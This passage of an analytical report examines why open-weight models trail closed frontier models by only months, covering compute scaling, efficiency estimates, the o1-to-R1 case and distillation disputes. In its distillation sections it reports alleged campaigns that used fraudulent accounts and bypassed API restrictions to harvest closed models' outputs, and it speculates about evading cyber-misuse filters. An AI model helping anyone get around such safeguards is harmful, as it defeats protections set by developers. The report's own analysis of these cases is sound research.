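where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The slope k averaged 0.168 on their scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and 24 points apart on the published ECI, so one unit is about 23 ECI points. Ten times as much compute then adds 0.168 × 2.3 = 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points.

At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 9 points is less than eight months of progress. The slope is uncertain, and the values for the three generations give a range of about five to nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute at about five times a year for the largest models, so tenfold growth takes about 17 months. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would be about 17 months behind in training compute and about eight months behind in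 score.

Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, describes the capability gap as steady at about six months and finds it surprising that open-weight models have kept so close to American companies with vastly greater resources. The logarithmic relation between compute and score explains some of this, but not all. With GPT-5's algorithms and an eleventh of its compute, Kimi K2.5 should have scored about nine points less than GPT-5. But Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, and Ho and colleagues estimate that six months of better algorithms add about three points, so the expected deficit is six points, compared with an actual deficit of 1.8.

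The missing four points are equivalent to about three times as much compute. K2.5 may have used its compute unusually well, or Moonshot may have tuned it to the tests. But the figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative, and a threefold error in it would explain the difference.

### What makes up for the missing compute

Better algorithms and data let a model learn more from each operation. DeepSeek, for example, developed its own form of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, and its own method of reinforcement learning. Such advances help explain why a 2026 model can beat GPT-4 with less compute. They explain less well how open-weight models keep up with closed models from the same period, because closed developers have improved their methods too.

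Sparse designs save compute directly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) plotted open-weight models' errors on GPQA Diamond against the cost of running the test. Dense models were the best value at low accuracy but levelled off at about 60% correct, and most of the best-value models above that were sparse. This doesn't prove that sparseness caused the improvement, because the sparse models were also newer and benefited from other advances.

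A third saving in compute comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developer has the model attempt problems, often in mathematics or programming, and reinforces the behavior that led to correct answers. Models such as o1 and R1 learned to reason at length this way. Epoch AI considers it a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations. Distillation from stronger models can also save compute.

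Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, which training compute doesn't include. GPT-4 didn't do this extra computation, so comparing its training compute with Kimi K2.5's exaggerates how much the compute needed for the same ability has fallen.

This extra computation shifts part of the cost from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond improve only about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark is held fixed. The effect was much smaller on the AIME mathematics contest and SWE-Bench Verified. Because of this shift in cost, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of how developers turn compute into performance, excludes reasoning models. Its data would have understated the compute behind their scores.

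### How fast efficiency improves

Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 3 to 60 times, partly because they measure different things. The last column shows how long a developer with a tenth of the compute would need to match a given closed model if only efficiency improved.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training compute needed for a given capability, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
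| 6× | Training compute needed for a given capability, from models at the capability frontier | 15 months |
| 9× | The same, from the models with the best algorithms of their time | 13 months |
| 16–60× | The least training compute with which any model has reached a given score, 2023–2025 | 7–10 months |

The first figure comes from a 2024 study that Ho also led. *The Price of Progress* finds 3× too, but for the computation needed to run a model, not to train one. It takes the fall in the price of using open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025 and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. It uses open-weight models because hosting companies compete to run them, which keeps prices close to costs.

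The estimates of 6× and 9× come from Ho and colleagues' later work on the method behind the ECI. They used the slope k to calculate b, the quality of the algorithms and data, for every model with a known training compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, a year. They left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the compute spent on the model they learned from.

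This estimate is very uncertain because the slope varies widely between model generations. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues trust the last figure less but found no good reason to discard it. Their full range runs from 1× to 50×. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale.

That assumption is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7× a year, with a gain at small scales that may have been only 20-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the gain it measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Because a few large advances account for most of the progress, an average over ten years may not describe any particular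 year well.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score level, it picked out every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to those models to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median rate across levels was 16× a year. An average weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60× a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given score halves about every two months.

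This estimate matches what open-weight developers do more closely than the others, since it measures the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. It also includes the gains from reasoning training, which the 2024 study's data largely predate. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 6× estimate, agrees that 3× is too low for developers who are catching up.

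But 60× could be too high for several reasons. If the first model to reach a level used far more training compute than it needed, as Grok 4 seems to have done, almost any successor will look much more efficient. At the levels without such models, the gains are still about 17× to 26× a year. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to the tests, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when the model runs. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

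The open-weight models in the earlier table provide a rough check. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 ECI points more than GPT-4. Reaching that score with GPT-4's algorithms would have taken about 330 times GPT-4's compute, but Kimi K2.5 used 3.6 times less compute than GPT-4. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1,200 in just under three years, or 12× a year. The slopes for the three Llama generations give between 9× and 27× a year.

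The same calculation gives only 6× a year between the May 2025 version of R1 and Kimi K2.5. Both are reasoning models, so this period excludes the one-off gain from the switch to reasoning models. Two models eight months apart are weak evidence, but they suggest that the rates from 2023 to 2025 may not predict later rates well.

### When frontier performance fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a separate lag, between frontier models and models that fit on a consumer graphics card. It estimated that models of the second kind match the performance of a frontier model a year or less after its release.

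Memory is the main constraint here. If each weight takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, a card with 32 gigabytes has room for at most 64 billion weights, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working space. Sparse models still have to keep all their weights in memory. Qwen3-235B Thinking uses only 22 billion weights for each token, but different tokens need different ones, and all 235 billion take up almost 118 gigabytes.

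Developers can instead train a small model on far more text. According to Epoch AI, the ratio of training tokens to active weights in open-weight models has grown by 3.1× a year since 2022. In recent models it is about 20 times the ratio given by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a set of formulas from 2022 for getting the most capability from a given amount of training compute. Training these models takes more compute than training a larger model of equal ability, but they are cheaper to run and easier to fit on a small machine.

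Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate of the consumer lag by the end of October 2026, but its May table allows a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which would take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, which closed models had passed ten to eleven months earlier, in March or April 2025. On the same day, the best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K2.5, was 6.6 months behind, so the need to fit on a home graphics card added about four months. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because the score is for Alibaba's hosted version and compression usually makes a model slightly worse.

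## What the lag shows about the spread of know-how

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the closed frontier while using a fraction of its training compute. This is consistent with know-how spreading quickly between AI companies but does not establish it, because the lag measures only how long open-weight models took to reach a score. Several processes could produce the same lag, including one in which no know-how spreads.

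### Rival explanations

The table lists the main explanations and what each one predicts if it is the main cause.

| Explanation | What the follower gains | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A description of the technique | Followers catch up quickly on published techniques and slowly on secret ones |
| Rediscovery | The knowledge that something can be done | Several developers succeed soon after the first, even if they can't use its model |
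| Movement of staff | Unpublished details and practical experience | Companies that hire from the leader catch up first |
| Distillation | The leader's outputs, as training data | Open-weight models do worst at tasks that closed models refuse, and the lag grows if developers lose access |
| Diminishing returns to compute | Nothing | The score gap is small even without any transfer, and grows with the compute gap |

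These causes can work together, since a developer can hire a rival's researcher, read the rival's papers and train on its model's answers in the same year. scaling01 also suggests simpler possible explanations for the recent surge in Chinese scores. Developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests, or the analysis may have picked out the two fastest-improving companies during a lucky period.

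### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the most discussed case. OpenAI and DeepSeek still disagree about how R1 could follow o1-preview within 130 days.

Other developers had clues before o1 came out. Cloutier and colleagues point to OpenAI's paper on process rewards, a way of training a model by grading each step of its reasoning, and its hiring of Noam Brown. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

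In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI attributed the model's performance to reinforcement learning on its chain of thought (the working that a model writes before its answer) and included charts showing that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. OpenAI kept the algorithm and the training problems secret, and hid the raw chain of thought from users.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek gave V3, its existing base model, problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. An experimental version called R1-Zero learned to reason at length this way without first being trained on worked solutions. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with training on a few thousand worked solutions, which made the reasoning easier to read, and then used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published the learning method, GRPO, seven months before OpenAI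 released o1. If this account is accurate, the main thing DeepSeek learned from OpenAI was that reinforcement learning on this scale was worth the expense.

OpenAI gives a different account. It accused DeepSeek of bypassing the API's restrictions to obtain o1's hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, traces the public accusations to David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, in January 2025. Just Security reports that OpenAI has also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models. None of this establishes how much of R1's ability, if any, came from OpenAI's outputs.

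R1-Zero is the best evidence that copied reasoning was not essential. It isn't conclusive, because the base model was trained on web text, which by 2024 contained a lot of text generated by ChatGPT.

Other companies' experience also suggests that the central idea was easy to rediscover. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If true, a well-staffed laboratory could copy the idea quickly, and most of the 130 days may have gone into training and refining R1.

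A case from biology is clearer evidence, because distillation can't explain it. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures, in late 2020, but held back the code and most of the details. A small academic team that knew only the broad design came fairly close to reproducing the program within seven months. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold also used about half as much compute. Knowing that a problem is solvable, and roughly how, can evidently save a follower years of work, though this copy was clearly worse than the original.

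After R1's release in January 2025, other developers had a published recipe, a model they could run, and reasoning they could read and train on. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. A short lag after R1's release is therefore much weaker evidence of rediscovery than R1's own 130-day lag.

### Making up for a tenfold spending gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). Epoch AI considers whether companies with little compute could make up for it with better ideas, imitation or distillation. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps poorer companies more than richer ones, because a tenfold gap is still tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

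Poorer companies probably don't have an advantage in finding better ideas. A shortage of chips pushes them towards risky designs that use less compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a company with more of it can test more ideas. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

The richer companies can also pay staff more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason.

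Imitation helps poorer companies more, but it has limits. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while others move the opposite way, and closed developers can read everything open ones publish. Even a company that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the results of other companies' experiments.

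Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. Its evidence comes mostly from developers that trained small models on larger ones. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-weight version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72% for R1, while the 1.5-billion-weight version scored 34%. The saving in compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold on MATH.

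Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute needed by several times, but probably not by ten. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. The argument is sensible, but Epoch AI compares total spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, so a company with ten times the budget may not spend ten times as much on its next model.

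### Why so much more money buys so small a lead

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert was surprised that American companies have kept a lead of only about six months despite having far more compute, purchased data and user data. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, wonders whether diminishing returns to compute are the reason.

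The estimate that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will be about eight months behind assumes that its algorithms and data are as good as the leader's. But closed developers spend heavily on experiments to improve theirs, so a follower with a tenth of the budget should have worse ones. If it doesn't, the leaders' discoveries are spreading, the follower is making its own, or it is using outputs copied from the leaders' models in place of those discoveries.

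A follower can also avoid some of the closed developer's failed experiments by starting with an approach that has already worked. The closed developer had to pay for the failures too, so catching up costs less than it spent on research.

China's open-weight developers may also learn from one another faster than American companies do. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories that deliberately build on their peers' published work. In Silicon Valley, by his account, researchers share technical secrets more informally, in conversations with friends after work. If he is right, a new Chinese model may draw as much on the work of other Chinese companies as on that of the leading American ones.

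The lead may also be larger than the scores suggest. Lambert thinks the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter. According to weijinresearch's summary of his views, *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, closed developers can also keep improving their models by learning from how customers use them. Open-weight developers see little of this usage because their models often run on other people's machines. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where public code to learn from is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

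### The distillation dispute

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
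| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and rewording politically sensitive ones |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The account data could identify who sent the queries, but not what caused the progress. Anthropic also had an interest in making this claim, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

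The US government took up the charge in an April White House memorandum, arguing that models built this way fall short of the originals but can look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. The dates also make the claim doubtful, because Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Lambert judges in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it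 gives* that Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though they could help later models.

On 8 September a US advisory accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of distillation campaigns dating back to at least late 2024. The advisory claimed that companies that do this have "significantly shorter AI development timelines", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

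American developers also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 early in fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Moonshot's licence for Kimi allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' outputs. The legal difference matters in the dispute, but developers get the same kind of technical benefit in both cases.

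Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. The same article cites a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new DeepSeek model relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published records that would confirm The Information's report.

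### How much distillation adds

The policy researcher Miles Brundage has pointed out that nobody has properly quantified how distillation affects the gap. The available figures measure the amount of data or the gains of small models, and none gives the effect on the gap in months.

Interconnects estimates that each exchange in Anthropic's February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next model, but on the same assumption they contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models contained only about four billion, so even a campaign as small as DeepSeek's might have helped with a narrow skill.

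*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures the effect directly on a very small scale. It compares Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, fine-tuned on the written reasoning of three closed models with the same model trained on questions and answers alone.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
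| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Llama's gain on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K is very large, but its score before training was below 1%, which suggests that it could hardly set out an answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to present answers. On the harder problems in MATH, training on the closed models' reasoning added only one to five percentage points more than training on plain answers did. A frontier developer already has a model that can reason, so it would probably gain much less than Llama did on GSM8K.

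The experiment also shows why closed developers hide the chain of thought. Llama learned most from the full text of the reasoning, less from summaries of it, and generally least from answers alone.

Lambert argues that distillation's effect on leading models is shrinking. Distillation helps most in supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in which a model imitates good examples, and especially when a developer is entering a new field. The later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, now accounts for more of the final performance. Builders of fully open reasoning models have also often got better results by distilling from smaller models than from the strongest one.

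Lambert's position isn't entirely settled. On 17 February he wrote that constant distillation probably explained a large portion of the catching up, although less so as reinforcement learning grew. A few days later, in his response to Anthropic's accusations, he would not call it a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training. Beren (2026) argues more firmly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start a model reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access will be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies that lack the data Xiaomi or ByteDance has.

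Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving from distillation can be roughly converted into months. Making training g times more efficient adds about 3.8 × ln(g) points on the ECI, based on the slope that Ho and colleagues measured in Meta's Llama models. A threefold saving therefore adds 4.2 points, or 3.6 months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. A sixfold saving adds 6.9 points, or 5.9 months. Open-weight models that trail by four to six months with distillation would trail by about eight to twelve without it.

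That is probably close to an upper limit. The sixfold figure comes from Olmo 3, which used a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models but also had improvements other than distillation. Developers who lost access to closed models would also switch to other teacher models, including the best open-weight ones. The true effect could be from a few weeks to several months.

### What a short lag implies for AI timelines

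The open-weight lag starts only once a closed developer has turned a new idea into a working product. It therefore excludes the time the idea took to reach that point, which anyone forecasting how fast AI will advance needs to know. Even when the lag is only a few months, new ideas may take longer than that to improve the best models.

Reasoning models show how different the two periods can be. OpenAI published its process-reward paper in May 2023 and released o1-preview more than 15 months later. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after that. The 15 months are only a rough guide to the first period, because o1 drew on more than one idea and OpenAI hasn't published its history. A forecaster would still need to estimate the first period, and R1's lag contains no information about it.

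Fast imitation can indirectly speed up progress at the frontier. Closed developers read open research, and competition may push them to release sooner. Measuring either effect would require evidence about the closed developers.

The lag also leaves out the time between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek-V2 caught up 14 months after the release, or about 21 months after training ended. A forecaster estimating how long one company can have a capability to itself should use the longer figure.

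The usual look-back lag is too short to predict when others will have today's best capabilities. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but projected that Chinese models would need 6.6 to 12.5 months from the release of Claude Mythos Preview to reach its level. The projection is much less certain because it relies on extrapolated trends and an estimated score for Mythos.

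The cause of the lag matters most for predicting what would happen if closed developers slowed down. Companies that rely on copied outputs, or on the leader to show what is possible, would catch up and then slow down too. Companies with strong research of their own could keep improving. The two kinds of company would look the same on a chart of the lag until the slowdown came. A follower that relies on distillation could still take the lead, since a model can surpass its teacher. Interconnects gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model at the time, partly, in Lambert's view, because it had learned from internal versions of Opus.

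Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones because closed developers can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be a larger version of the Llama experiment. A developer would train two copies of a strong base model with the same compute, one with closed models' outputs and one without, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. The developer could measure the difference in capability with private tests in many subjects and use the ECI to convert it into months. The experiment would be expensive, and the companies best placed to run it have little reason to publish the result.

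Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation created a natural experiment in autumn 2026. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. If Claude's outputs were a main reason Chinese models were catching up, those that began training after the change should fall further behind, especially in coding and tool use, which the distillers targeted.

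The result will be hard to interpret, because developers still have the data they collected earlier and, according to reports cited by IBTimes UK, the restrictions pushed some of them towards OpenAI. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot was already offering the model in October. A fair test would need models trained well after the change and similar restrictions at OpenAI and Google.

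Kimi K3 had weak results in exploit building, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain this. The filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few examples of this work. Moonshot may instead have given less attention to cyber skills, which none of the 35 benchmarks it published with K3 tested.

Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, copying is an unlikely explanation, because few organisations had access to Mythos. Unless Z.ai got round the filters on public Claude models, it probably developed much of this skill in some other way, which is some evidence of independent work, at least in exploit development.

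The models' writing is much weaker evidence. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, and researchers can compare the words that different models overuse. One such comparison suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Similar phrasing may be a sign that one model's training data included another's text, but it can't show how much the model learned from that text.

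scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration in scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate, and tuning to the tests would produce the same pattern. Checking the same models on private tests would help to rule that out.

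To tell whether know-how spreads through published methods, rediscovery or staff moves, researchers need records of what each developer knew and when. They could list important techniques, note whether the inventor published or concealed each one, and date its first use elsewhere. If secret techniques spread as fast as published ones, even to companies that hired none of the inventor's staff, rediscovery would be the likelier explanation. Outsiders can already date the published techniques, but they would need the companies' help to date the secret ones.
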